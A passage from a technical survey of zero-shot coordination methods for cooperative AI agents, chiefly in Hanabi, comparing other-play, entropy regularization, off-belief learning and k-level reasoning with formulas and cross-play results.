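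A third difficulty is theoretical. Treutlein and colleagues formalised the problem that other-play is meant to solve as a game. Each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy of the same task and trains a team on it, and the designers' agents then play together on the original task. Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play can fall short of the best possible result in this game, because it may have several optimal solutions that are incompatible with each other.

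Their example has two levers and two rounds. The players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Each sees the other's first choice before the second round. Without shared labels, they can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Both rules are optimal for other-play, and relabelling the levers doesn't turn one into the other.

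If the players miss in the first round, they choose at random again. They can't agree that player one stays put and player two switches, because Treutlein and colleagues let relabelling exchange the players too. The first round averages 0, as does the second after a miss, so the overall average depends on the half of games that began with a match. Two players who both repeat or both switch after a match average 0.5 over both rounds, while a repeater and a switcher average −0.5. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, other-play learned to repeat about as often as it learned to switch.

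Treutlein and colleagues propose a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, ranks them with an agreed formula that ignores labels, and keeps the highest-ranked one. Their formula was a neural network with fixed random weights, which assigned numbers to records of play after a program had replaced the original labels with neutral ones. When each designer chose from up to 32 policies, cross-play scores came close to the best possible in two small games. They also proved that an ideal version of the method solves the formal problem.

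They nevertheless found the solution unsatisfactory. Zero-shot coordination is meant to rule out arbitrary agreements made in advance, and agreeing on the random weights of a ranking network is such an agreement. A preference for simple policies would be easier to defend, since a stranger might well think of a simple policy such as repeating a choice that worked.

In other cases, none of the tied policies is sensible. Treutlein and colleagues' second game gives one player an extra task in a final round, so the players are no longer interchangeable. After a failed first round, other-play has one particular player switch levers, though a stranger would have little reason to expect that player to switch. Treutlein and colleagues prefer a policy in which both players choose at random, but other-play doesn't learn it, so a tie-breaker can't select it.

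They suggested letting designers share high-level ideas about training but not code, parameters or random seeds. This is closer to the intended meaning of zero-shot coordination, though they admitted that nobody can say exactly what separates a high-level idea from an implementation detail.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) keeps the idea of scrambling labels but gives agents a way to reach agreement during the game. In its test, two players must privately pick the same card out of five. Each sees the colours and positions in a different order, so rules such as "take the red one" or "take the one on the left" don't work. The players can point at cards before they choose, and must use that time to agree on one.

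### Building symmetry into the network

The plain version of other-play left a gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi. Treutlein and colleagues suspected that incompatible best solutions might be the cause, but training may also have failed to make the agents fully indifferent to colour.

Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, provide some evidence on this. Their method guarantees indifference to a chosen set $G$ of relabellings by averaging a network $\psi$ over all of them:

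$$S(\psi)(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}K_g^{-1}\,\psi(L_g x).$$

For each relabelling $g$, the program changes the colours in the agent's observation $x$ ($L_g$), runs the network, and translates the recommended actions back into the original colours ($K_g^{-1}$). Averaging the results gives an equivariant policy whatever the network has learned, provided that combining any two relabellings in $G$ gives another in $G$. The method averages the network's memory in the same way, and designers can apply it to an already trained agent.

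Averaging over all 120 arrangements would have taken a lot of computation, so Muglich and colleagues used sets of five and ten. With the set of ten, average cross-play scores rose from 2.52 to 3.61 for the SAD agents and from 10.53 to 13.62 for a group trained with independent Q-learning. The other-play agents improved from 15.32 to 16.48, and the share of their games that ended in a third failed play fell from 30.8% to 24.6%.

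This averaging leaves an equivariant network unchanged, so the improvement shows that other-play hadn't made its agents fully indifferent to colour, even though they had trained with all 120 arrangements. But the improvement closes only a little over one point of the gap. Averaging over more arrangements might have closed more of it. However, if a network plays very differently under each relabelling, averaging its choices can produce something close to a random agent, which is perfectly equivariant but plays Hanabi very badly.

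### Learning which policies are equivalent

If much of the disagreement has nothing to do with colour, a method needs a broader idea of which policies are equivalent. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, drop the requirement that a relabelling preserve the rules. They ask only that it turn every best self-play policy into another best self-play policy:

$$\Phi^{ER}=\{\phi:\phi(\pi)\in\Pi_*\text{ for every }\pi\in\Pi_*\}.$$

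$\Pi_*$ contains the best policies among those that try every action with some probability and favour actions with higher expected returns. This prevents the definition from ignoring positions that a perfect player would never reach. All ordinary symmetries qualify, and others can too. Suppose two players can match on one action and earn a point at once, or match on another and earn the same point a step later. Swapping the actions changes how the game unfolds, so the swap isn't a symmetry of the rules. But both ways of matching are equally good, and strangers can't tell which one their partner will choose.

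An agent can look for such relabellings without knowing the rules. It first trains several self-play policies and freezes them. It then picks two actions to exchange and trains a second network to alter the observations until the frozen policies score well again. In Hanabi, each designer trained six policies, tried 64 random exchanges of actions and kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score. The designer then ran other-play with those 11. The comparison used five agents of each kind, all based on independent PPO:

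| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| With other-play, all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| With other-play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Eleven learned relabellings did far better than all 120 correct ones. Muglich and colleagues also averaged the finished other-play agents over the colour symmetries, as in the earlier work on equivariant networks. This raised the agents' median cross-play score only from 8.14 to 8.70, so colour codes seem to explain little of the remaining failure, at least for these agents.

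The results in Overcooked V2 are less encouraging. In the one kitchen that Muglich and colleagues tested, the method raised average cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because the agents became much worse with their own partners. The method also depends heavily on which policies each designer starts with, and it can't solve the two-lever game, because exchanging actions and observations doesn't turn a repeater into a switcher. The difficulty disappears with three levers, because players who match can repeat, since the other two levers look alike, and players who miss can both move to the lever that neither has used.

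### Keeping choices random for longer

Forkel and colleagues got a better result in Hanabi by changing one setting of a standard algorithm. Independent PPO normally includes entropy regularization, a small bonus for keeping action choices random. The entropy of a choice is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\pi(\cdot\mid\tau))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tau)\log\pi(a\mid\tau),$$

which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. A weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If training comes to rest, the policy has the form

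$$\pi(a\mid\tau)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q(\tau,a)}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $Q(\tau,a)$ is the return the agent can expect after action $a$ if everyone goes on playing the current policy. A larger $\alpha$ makes the agent respond less sharply to differences in expected return.

The three-action game from the previous section shows why this can prevent arbitrary choices. In that game, matching on the first or second action scores 2 and mixing them up scores −2. Suppose a partner chooses the first action slightly more often than the second, by a margin $\delta$. The first action is then worth $4\delta$ more than the second. If the learner takes each of them with probability about $p$, then by the formula it also favors the first, by a margin of roughly $4p\delta/\alpha$.

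If $\alpha$ is less than $4p$, the learner leans further than its partner did, the partner then leans further still, and a convention forms. Above $4p$, each response is weaker than the last and the lean disappears. At the turning point, $p$ is about 0.27, which puts the threshold near $\alpha=1.1$. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, agents stopped breaking the symmetry at a value of $\alpha$ between 1.0 and 1.2.

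Agents trained this way still choose at random much of the time, which would be disastrous in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues therefore make each agent always take its most likely action after training. In the small game, that is the safe third action, which the agents choose about 45% of the time near the threshold. The formula gives the highest probability to the action with the highest expected return, so a policy can look close to random and still rank its options correctly.

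### What the theorem guarantees

Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, training has exactly one resting point, and an idealized learner reaches it from any start. A symmetry maps any resting point to a resting point, so it must leave this one unchanged, which means the policy there is equivariant.

The idealized learner stores separate numbers for every possible history and moves continuously in the exact direction of improvement. Real Hanabi agents use neural networks and take finite steps based on noisy estimates. An earlier version of the theorem also covered finite, noisy steps, but Forkel and colleagues later found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim in an erratum, though they still think it is true. The theorem also gives no useful estimate of the threshold in a particular game. The threshold could be so high that the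 agents learn almost nothing.

The effect of the bonus also depends on its form. PPO's usual bonus encourages randomness only in the current choice. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, another common objective, also rewards an agent for reaching positions where it can act randomly later. Forkel and colleagues modify the three-action game so that players who earn 2 points enter a second round with ten worthless actions. The maximum-entropy objective rewards players for reaching that round because they can choose randomly among the ten actions. A larger bonus therefore gives them more reason to match on the first or second action, which breaks the symmetry.

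### Results in Hanabi

For two players, Forkel and colleagues found that a weight of 0.05 worked best. They trained four new agents with it so that lucky runs wouldn't inflate the final score. These agents averaged 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. With a weight of 0.01, the cross-play score had been only 15.45. The best earlier cross-play score was 24.30, from a much more specialized method.

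The approach also worked in larger teams, where agents with the small bonus had failed almost completely. Forkel and colleagues tested a standard network with memory and another that processes public and private information separately:

| Players | Bonus weight | Standard network: self-play | Standard network: cross-play | Separate processing: self-play | Separate processing: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
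| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

With the standard network, scores for four-player teams of separately trained agents rose from 0.31 points to 24.10. Agents with different bonus weights also played well together, as long as the weights were high enough and close to each other. Chirra and colleagues re-evaluated the two-player agents and got 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play, but the agents scored far lower with bots trained on human games.

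The bonus isn't the only setting that matters. PPO learns to predict how many points will follow from a position, and a setting called $\lambda$ controls how far training relies on those predictions rather than on the points the team goes on to score. If the predictions happen to favour one colour, they can push an agent towards a private code. With the bonus weight fixed at 0.05, Forkel and colleagues obtained these averages:

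| $\lambda$ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 1.0 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

Someone who tuned $\lambda$ for self-play would choose 0.8 and lose about 8 points with strangers. In the same set of tests, a bonus weight of 0.01 with $\lambda$ at 0.9 gave a cross-play score of 22.78, but the same settings gave 15.45 in the main experiment. Each figure comes from only four training runs, so the harm from a small bonus is hard to measure precisely. The results with the larger bonus at $\lambda=0.9$ are much more consistent.

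### Where high entropy fails

Players sometimes need to rely on their partners, and random play makes partners unreliable. Forkel and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of the pet-guessing game in which a guess still wins or loses 10 points and either player can end the game for 1 point. If Alice loses 3 points by showing Bob the pet, the best equivariant policy is for her to show it, and the team scores 7. Training with high entropy regularization finds this policy.

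If Alice loses 8 points for showing the pet, showing it is still the best equivariant policy, with a total of 2, but the method no longer finds it. According to the formula for the resting policy, with a bonus weight of 8, close to where the agents stopped breaking the symmetry under the 3-point penalty, Bob names the pet only about 71% of the time when he can see it. Otherwise he guesses wrong or takes the single point, so he earns about 6.8 points on average. That is more than enough to justify losing 3 points but not 8, so Alice learns to stop the game. Choosing the most likely action after training doesn't help, because Alice's most likely action is by then to stop the game. A smaller bonus makes Bob reliable, but the pair goes back to inventing a code.

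A second counterexample is a one-round game. Two players earn 3 points if they both choose the first action, 3 if they both choose the second, 2 if they both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. Strangers should choose the third. But when a partner chooses almost at random, the first two actions have higher expected returns, so a high bonus favors those two equally over the third. If the agents pick between them at random, they average 1.5 points instead of 2.

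The lever game has the same structure. Against a partner who pulls all ten levers about equally often, a 1-point lever earns 0.1 points on average and the 0.9 lever only 0.09. High entropy regularization would therefore lead the agents to choose among the nine 1-point levers and match about once in nine tries. Staying neutral between equivalent options doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose the one option that differs from the rest. Other-play solves this game easily, yet does worse than high entropy regularization in Hanabi.

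The problem also occurs beyond tiny examples, as in the card game Yokai. There, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only with a bonus so large that the agents barely learned to play. A more moderate bonus helps somewhat. In the easiest version of the game, Chirra and colleagues report cross-play scores of 1.6 for ordinary independent PPO, 4.1 for PPO with a high entropy bonus, and 4.8 for other-play. In self-play, both PPO versions score 7.5 and other-play scores 6.6.

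Chirra and colleagues did much better in Yokai by asking language models to write the agents as computer programs. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote separately averaged 7.3 with one another and 7.5 with their own copies. The models have learned from a great deal of human writing, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this shared knowledge may help the programs coordinate. The approach worked less well in Hanabi, where the best of the programs, without written conventions to follow, averaged 19.50 with one another, about 5 points below the high-entropy agents.

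## What does an agent learn if it reads no intentions into its partner's past moves?

Other-play and high entropy regularization let an agent infer meaning from its partner's choice of hint, but are designed to keep that meaning from being arbitrary. Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts by removing that inference. A private code works only if the receiver draws conclusions from the sender's choice of signal. If Bob treats Alice's choices as uninformative, she gains nothing by hiding a message in them and has to help him through what her hints literally say.

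### One policy for the past, another for the future

In self-play, an agent uses the policy it is learning to work out how its partner would have acted with other cards in view, which it has to know to interpret a hint. It uses the same policy to predict how its partner will respond to its next move. The two predictions can therefore reinforce each other, as they did in the two lamp codes.

Off-belief learning breaks this loop by using two policies. The agent interprets every past move as if all players had been following a fixed policy $\pi_0$, but expects everyone to follow the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$, from now on.

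The first half of this is a belief about the past. For player $i$ with partner $j$, it has the form

$$\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i)\propto\mathcal{B}_G(\tau\mid\tau^i)\prod_t\pi_0(a_t\mid\tau^j_t),$$

where the product runs over the partner's past actions. The first factor is the grounded belief. The second gives more weight to histories in which $\pi_0$ would have been likely to make the moves that player $i$ saw.

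The second half is a value for each action:

$$Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i)=\sum_\tau\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i)\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\right].$$

Here $s$ is the current state in history $\tau$, $\tau'$ is the history after action $a$, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau')$ is the return the team can expect if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from there. The value is counterfactual, because the partner was really following $\pi_1$ all along. The agent then favours actions with higher values:

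$$\pi_1(a\mid\tau^i)=\frac{\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i)/T\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a'\mid\tau^i)/T\right)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. The formula is the same as for entropy regularization, but $T$ can be very small here because off-belief learning doesn't depend on randomness to prevent codes.

If $\pi_0$ chooses uniformly at random, every factor in the product is the same whatever cards the players hold, so the factors cancel and only the grounded belief remains. When Alice names green on the first turn, Bob still learns that his card is green and gives it a 30% chance of being playable, but he infers nothing from her choice to name it. Hints are still useful because their literal content changes what he does next.

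In Hanabi the cancellation is slightly imperfect, because a random player can choose only among legal hints and the number of those depends on the partner's hand. If all five plays and all five discards are also available, a hand with five colours and five ranks leaves 20 legal actions, while a hand with two colours and three ranks leaves 15. The random player gives each legal hint with a probability of 1/20 in the first case and 1/15 in the second, so receiving a hint makes the less varied hand a little more likely. When Fukushima and colleagues simulated partners who hint this way, plays failed only 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted.

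### The pet game without a code

The pet game, in which only Alice knows the pet and Bob has to guess it, shows how the two halves work together. Begin with Bob. A random Alice lights the lamp equally often for cats and dogs, so the lamp tells him nothing. A guess is worth 0 on average, and he does better by taking the sure 0.5 points. If he can see the pet, he names it and earns 10, which leaves the team 5 after the cost of removing the barrier. Alice expects Bob to act this way in the future, which gives her the following options:

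| Alice's move | Bob's reply | Team's return |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | Takes the sure points | 0.5 |
| Lamp off | Takes the sure points | 0.5 |
| End the game | None | 1 |
| Remove the barrier | Names the pet | 5 |

She removes the barrier. This calculation doesn't depend on chance, so separately trained pairs reach the same answer and earn 5 points with each other, while the self-play pairs averaged about 0.

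If Alice starts with a code, she gives it up. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* describes this with a similar game, in which Bob guesses a card's colour and Alice can either send a 1 or a 2 for free or pay a dollar to send the true colour. She begins by sending 1 for blue and 2 for red. Bob treats the numbers as if a random player had sent them, so he guesses consistently only when she sends the colour itself. Alice finds that the numbers don't help him and starts paying to send the colour.

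Off-belief learning also works in the version of the pet game where high entropy regularization failed, in which removing the barrier subtracts 8 points. With a low temperature, Bob is almost perfectly reliable when he sees the pet, so showing it to him is worth the penalty for Alice, and he still ignores the lamp.

### Three theorems and their conditions

Hu and colleagues prove three results about exact off-belief learning in games of limited length where players take turns.

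**Uniqueness.** For any $\pi_0$ and any temperature above zero, there is only one possible $\pi_1$. The proof works backwards from the last turn. The agent's beliefs depend on $\pi_0$, which is fixed, so the value of each action on the last turn depends only on those beliefs and the rewards. The formula turns these values into one set of probabilities. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier turn in order, back to the first. The proof can't start this way in self-play, because beliefs on the last turn depend on how the agent would have acted earlier.

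Turn-taking matters because a partner's simultaneous move is neither a past move nor a future one. In the lever game, suppose both players use $\pi_1$ to predict each other's simultaneous choice. If they expect lever three, they pull it because it earns 1 point, but the same is true of the other eight levers marked 1. The temperature matters because it determines how an agent handles ties. Without it, separate runs could choose differently between two equally good actions.

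Even when training has a unique answer, that answer can be bad. If the players pull their levers one after the other and the second can't see the first one's choice, the second assumes that the first chose at random. As with high entropy regularization, the second player therefore prefers the nine 1-point levers to the 0.9 lever. The first player expects this and does the same, and at a low temperature they rarely match. Agents from separate runs would be perfectly compatible, but they would all play badly.

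**Improvement.** The new policy scores at least as well as $\pi_0$ when each plays with its own copies, apart from a loss that disappears as the temperature approaches zero. To see why, imagine a team that follows $\pi_0$ throughout. Switch its last turn to $\pi_1$, then its last two turns, and continue back to the first. Each time, the player whose turn has just changed reached its position through moves by $\pi_0$ and will continue with $\pi_1$. Off-belief learning assumes exactly this, so the player's values are correct and its choice is at least as good as $\pi_0$'s, apart from the random choices that the temperature adds. With $|A|$ actions, that randomness costs at most $T\ln|A|$ points a turn. Over $t_{\max}$ turns this gives

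$$J(\pi_1)\ge J(\pi_0)-t_{\max}T\ln|A|.$$

The guarantee is of little use when $\pi_0$ is random, since a random Hanabi team scores almost nothing, but it becomes more useful when $\pi_0$ is already a good policy.

If $\pi_0$ chooses its actions with fixed probabilities regardless of what it has seen, then $\pi_1$ approaches an optimal grounded policy as the temperature approaches zero. Such a policy always takes the action with the highest expected return under the grounded belief, assuming all players keep choosing actions this way.

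Because the solution is unique, off-belief learning also handles the symmetries that designers must list for other-play. A uniformly random policy treats all colours alike, and $\pi_1$ must too, or swapping two colours would give a second solution. Off-belief learning also removes codes that do not depend on colour. Other-play allowed one agent to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", but a grounded Bob would need some other reason to play it.

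### Training on hands nobody holds

Hanabi has too many possible hands for exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues use neural networks and a simulator. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Train a belief network on games in which everyone follows $\pi_0$. The network receives a player's history and predicts that player's hand one card at a time, from oldest to newest.
2. Have copies of the current $\pi_1$ play ordinary games together.
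3. On each turn, draw a hand for the acting player from the belief network, and set up a copy of the game with that fictitious hand in place of the real one.
4. In the copy, let the player move and the partner reply, both using $\pi_1$, and stop at the player's next turn.
5. Add the points from those two moves to the network's estimate of what will follow, and adjust the value of the player's move towards the total.
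6. Discard the copy and continue the real game.

For two players, the target in the fifth step is

$$G'_t=r'_t+\gamma r'_{t+1}+\gamma^2\max_aQ(a\mid\tau'^{\,i}_{t+2}),$$

where the primes mark rewards and histories from the copy. It includes the partner's reply because a hint earns nothing until someone acts on it.

Without the fictitious hand, Bob could learn a private code. Suppose Alice happens to name red more often when Bob's newest card is playable. In the real games, playing that card after a red hint would often work, so Bob would learn the code if he trained on real outcomes. But the belief network was trained on random play, which doesn't contain the code. It draws hands that fit the literal hint but in which the newest card is often unplayable, so Bob loses lives in the copies if he plays that card on the hint alone.

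The target is still an approximation. When the network estimates what will follow at the player's next turn, it treats the partner's reply as a move by $\pi_0$, although $\pi_1$ made it. The result also depends on how accurately the belief network predicts hands.

This procedure requires a simulator that can replace hidden cards in the middle of a game and continue from there, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require. Such a simulator is easy to provide for a card game, but much harder for a task that the designer can only observe from outside.

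Off-belief learning is also slow. Forkel and colleagues built their own version using PPO and trained the first policy for 10 billion turns and each of five further policies for 5 billion. One run took more than 240 hours on a single graphics card, while one run of their high-entropy agents took a little over 40. The off-belief agents averaged 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play, where the high-entropy agents scored 24.45.

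### From literal hints to shared inferences

Repeating the method produces those further policies. Level 1 treats past moves as random, level 2 treats them as moves by a level 1 player, level 3 treats them as moves by a level 2 player, and so on. Each level needs a new belief network, trained on games played by the level below.

This allows conventions back in gradually. A level 1 Alice chooses hints for their literal usefulness, and a hint is often most useful when it helps Bob play a card soon. Suppose she names green with probability 0.4 when Bob's green card is playable, and with probability 0.1 when it isn't. Bob's grounded estimate of 30% then becomes

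$$\frac{0.3\times0.4}{0.3\times0.4+0.7\times0.1}\approx63\%.$$

A level 1 Bob ignores this difference, but a level 2 Bob uses it. A level 2 Alice expects him to, so she can point out playable cards with fewer hints. The hint now means more than the rules guarantee, but both players can work out the extra meaning from Alice's reason for giving it. If level 1 is the same in every run, the inferences level 2 builds on it should also be the same.

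In the pet game, nothing changes at higher levels. A level 1 Alice has no reason to use the lamp differently for cats and dogs, so a level 2 Bob still learns nothing from the lamp. Adding levels produces a signal only where the agent at the level below already had some reason to prefer one action over another.

In two-player Hanabi, level 1 averaged 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. An agent can therefore place about 21 of the 25 cards without inferring anything from its partner's choices, and do almost as well with an unfamiliar partner. Level 4 averaged 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. It regained most of the points level 1 had lost by ignoring conventions, but the gap between self-play and cross-play grew from 0.07 to 0.34 points.

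Hu and colleagues released five agents for each level. Fukushima and Puphal note that the archive also includes a fifth level that doesn't appear in the original results.

Partners from other training methods are a harder test. Hu and colleagues used three such partners, which *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* describes. Rank Bot is an other-play agent that almost always points out a playable card by naming its rank. Color Bot received extra reward for colour hints early in training and learned to communicate through colours instead. Clone Bot learned to predict human moves from 208,974 games on Board Game Arena.

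Level 4's scores with these partners varied widely. It scored 21.78 with Color Bot, only about 2 points less than with other level 4 agents, but 14.46 with Rank Bot. With Clone Bot, which imitates human play, it scored 16.76 in the original paper and 16.00 in the k-level paper. Other-play agents did much worse with two of the three, scoring 4.05 with Color Bot and 8.55 with Clone Bot. Still, level 4 agents scored far higher with one another than with Rank Bot or Clone Bot, so their agreement about which inferences to build on level 1 evidently doesn't extend to partners that didn't start from level 1.

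### Best responses to a simpler partner

Building policies in levels is older than off-belief learning. Behavioural economists use k-level reasoning to describe people who think a limited number of steps ahead. A level 0 player acts at random, and each higher level $k$ player gives the best response to level $k-1$. In a cognitive hierarchy, a level $k$ player instead responds to a mixture of all the levels below.

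Both approaches start with a random policy, as off-belief learning does, but they assume the partner follows it in the future as well as the past. In the pet game, a random Bob often ignores or misnames a pet he can see, so a level 1 Alice would waste 5 points by removing the barrier to show it to him. She takes 1 point by ending the game instead. She learns to remove the barrier only at level 2, when her partner is a level 1 Bob who names what he sees. Off-belief learning reaches that policy at level 1.

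The level 2 Bob's partner is the level 1 Alice, who ends the game at once, so he gets almost no practice at responding to the lamp. An exact calculation with a little randomness would show that the lamp means nothing. A neural network might instead develop an accidental preference, such as guessing "cat" when the lamp is on and "dog" when it is off, and a level 3 Alice would benefit from using it.

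Something similar seems to happen in Hanabi. The k-level paper first trained the levels one after another, for 24 hours each. At level 5, agents scored 22.77 with the level 4 partner from their own run, but only 17.04 with level 4 partners from other runs. Games with these unfamiliar partners ended in a third failed play 19.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% with the familiar partner. In more than 90% of these failures, the agent expected a positive return from the fatal play and a negative one from a discard or a hint. These estimates made no sense, because discards and hints can't cost the team a life. This suggests the agent had reached positions unlike any in its training.

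Training all the levels at the same time largely fixed this. Each level practised with a partner that was still learning. Training the whole hierarchy took 24 hours, instead of 24 hours per level. Level 5 scored 23.47 with its own level 4 partner and 23.16 with unfamiliar ones, and the rate of failed games with unfamiliar partners fell from 19.8% to 0.6%.

The explanation in the k-level paper resembles the one for high entropy regularization. An untrained network chooses almost at random and becomes more decisive as it learns. A partner that changes throughout training therefore leads the agent into more varied positions, and its moves reveal less about the hidden cards than those of a finished policy. To check whether the moves reveal less, the k-level paper trained belief networks to predict hidden cards from games played by level 1 agents. The prediction error was 1.58 when the games came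 from the final agent and 1.70 when they came from snapshots taken throughout training. Higher levels therefore have to rely more on grounded information.

The paper's best version adds one more agent, which learns a best response to every level at once and practises mostly with the top two. The comparison also included off-belief learning and other-play:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
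|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | n/a | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| All levels together, plus best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |

The k-level methods need neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can replace hidden cards. A designer without such a simulator may reasonably accept a cross-play score half a point lower. When paired with Rank Bot, the best k-level version did clearly better than off-belief learning, but it did clearly worse with Color Bot.

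The k-level paper reports a new best result with Clone Bot, 16.59 against 16.00 for off-belief learning. But the original figure for off-belief learning was 16.76, which is higher than both. The two methods score too closely on this test to tell which is better.

Cognitive hierarchies did less well, even when all the levels trained together. Level 5 scored 21.65 in self-play, 21.42 in cross-play and 14.59 with Clone Bot. Many of its training partners came from the weakest levels, which often fail to act on hints or give unreliable ones, so the agent has less reason to hint.

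### What off-team learning repairs

Off-belief learning has its own problem with unfamiliar positions. The belief network trains on games of the level below but then has to predict hands in games of the level above. The difference is greatest at level 1, where the network trains on games by random players, who lose all their lives early and score close to zero. It must then predict hands in much longer games by agents that score around 20 points.

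*Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found that the network often produces impossible hands in these games, such as one in which a card contradicts a hint. The usual code checks for impossible hands and redraws them. To expose the problem, Cui and colleagues removed this check and gave the team two lives instead of three. The network then produced a possible hand on only about 83% of turns.

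Off-team belief learning teaches the belief network what a weaker policy's moves would mean in positions that only a stronger policy reaches. The stronger policy, from the level above, plays the real game. At each turn, the belief network draws a fictitious hand, the weaker policy from the level below makes the next move with that hand, and the result becomes a training example. More games played by the weaker policy alone wouldn't help much, because it rarely reaches the positions that matter. Training directly on the stronger policy's games would teach the network what that policy's moves reveal instead of what the weaker policy's moves reveal. Each off-team example relies on the network's own earlier predictions, so errors can carry over from one turn to the next.

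With this change, the network produced possible hands on more than 99.5% of turns. In the altered game without the check, the cross-play score rose from 16.71 to 21.15 at level 1, and from 22.53 to 23.83 at level 3. With the check restored, the level 3 score still rose from 23.05 to 23.76. But these experiments were designed to make the problem worse, and there is less to gain in ordinary Hanabi.

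A second change broadens the agents' own experience. In ordinary off-belief learning, an agent plays its real training games only with copies of itself. Because it interprets past moves through $\pi_0$ anyway, it can also learn from games with other partners without picking up their codes. Cui and colleagues had each level play with the levels just below and just above it, and trained the belief networks on the same wider range of games. They trained all levels together, and averaged cross-play over five runs:

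| Level | Off-belief learning | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.50 | 21.61 |
| 2 | 23.75 | 23.78 |
| 3 | 24.10 | 24.22 |
| 4 | 24.03 | 24.29 |
| 5 | 23.99 | 24.30 |

Without the changes, cross-play scores peaked at level 3 and then declined slightly, while the gap between self-play and cross-play grew from 0.41% of the self-play score at level 3 to 1.28% at level 5. With the changes, the gap stayed below 0.4% throughout. The final improvement is only about 0.3 points, but it shows that adding levels doesn't have to make runs less compatible with each other.

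Cui and colleagues also tried to prepare an agent for a particular outsider by adding 3,200 of that outsider's games to its training. Scores rose from 14.47 to 15.66 with Rank Bot and from 16.19 to 16.64 with Clone Bot, but the standard errors are about 0.6 and 0.2, so neither gain is clearly more than noise. In games with Clone Bot that ended in a third failed play, the ordinary off-belief agent was responsible only 10.8% of the time, and the extra training reduced this to 8.3%. Clone Bot caused most of these failures, and making the off-belief agent more accurate can do little about a partner who misreads its hints.

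Both changes are rules of thumb. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the changes don't converge to exact solutions and may fail if the two policies reach very different positions.

### What designers must agree on, and what agents cannot learn

Off-belief learning requires designers to agree on less than a shared code would, but they still have to choose the same starting policy and stop at the same level. An agent at each level interprets its partner's moves as if an agent one level below had made them, so a level 4 agent makes inferences that a level 1 partner never intended. Separate teams might also build different belief networks. Wolski and colleagues found that such details made little difference to other-play in Yokai, but they didn't test off-belief learning.

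Hu and colleagues' agents don't adapt to a partner during a game, which is their most serious limitation. Suppose a partner has named red three times, and each time the newest card turned out to be playable. A person would probably start to treat red as a signal to play the newest card. An off-belief agent remembers the three hints, but its training gave it no reason to learn from them. During training, the belief network always drew fictitious hands as if the policy one level below had given the hints, and the partner followed $\pi_1$ in every simulated continuation. If the real partner follows a different convention, the agent keeps interpreting that partner's hints the same way until the game ends.

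## Can an agent train with stand-ins for human partners?

An agent that doesn't adapt during a game might still cope with a stranger if it had practised with enough different partners. The agents in this research train for billions of turns, far more than people could play with them, so researchers use substitutes for human partners. Some generate varied artificial partners without human data, and others build partners that imitate the play in recorded human games.

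### Varied partners without human data

Most of the methods that use no human data first produce a population of partners and then train a common best response, a single policy that scores as well as possible across the whole population. A private code that works with one partner helps little if the others use different codes.

The simplest way to get varied partners is to rely on chance differences between training runs. Fictitious Co-Play, the method from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), trains many self-play agents separately, because agents that train together for a shared reward tend to end up playing alike. It also keeps copies of each agent from earlier in training as weaker partners. Dizdarević and colleagues built a Hanabi version with 144 partners, four copies from each of 36 training runs. Lucas and Allen object in *Any-Play* (2022) that the method neither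 measures variety nor ensures it.

Yu and colleagues made the usual partner less predictable instead of training with a population of partners. For the last fifth of training, they replaced 20% of the partner's moves with random ones. This raised the average cross-play score of VDN agents from 7.70 to 11.38. The average for SAD agents rose only from 14.12 to 14.70, which is within the margin of error.

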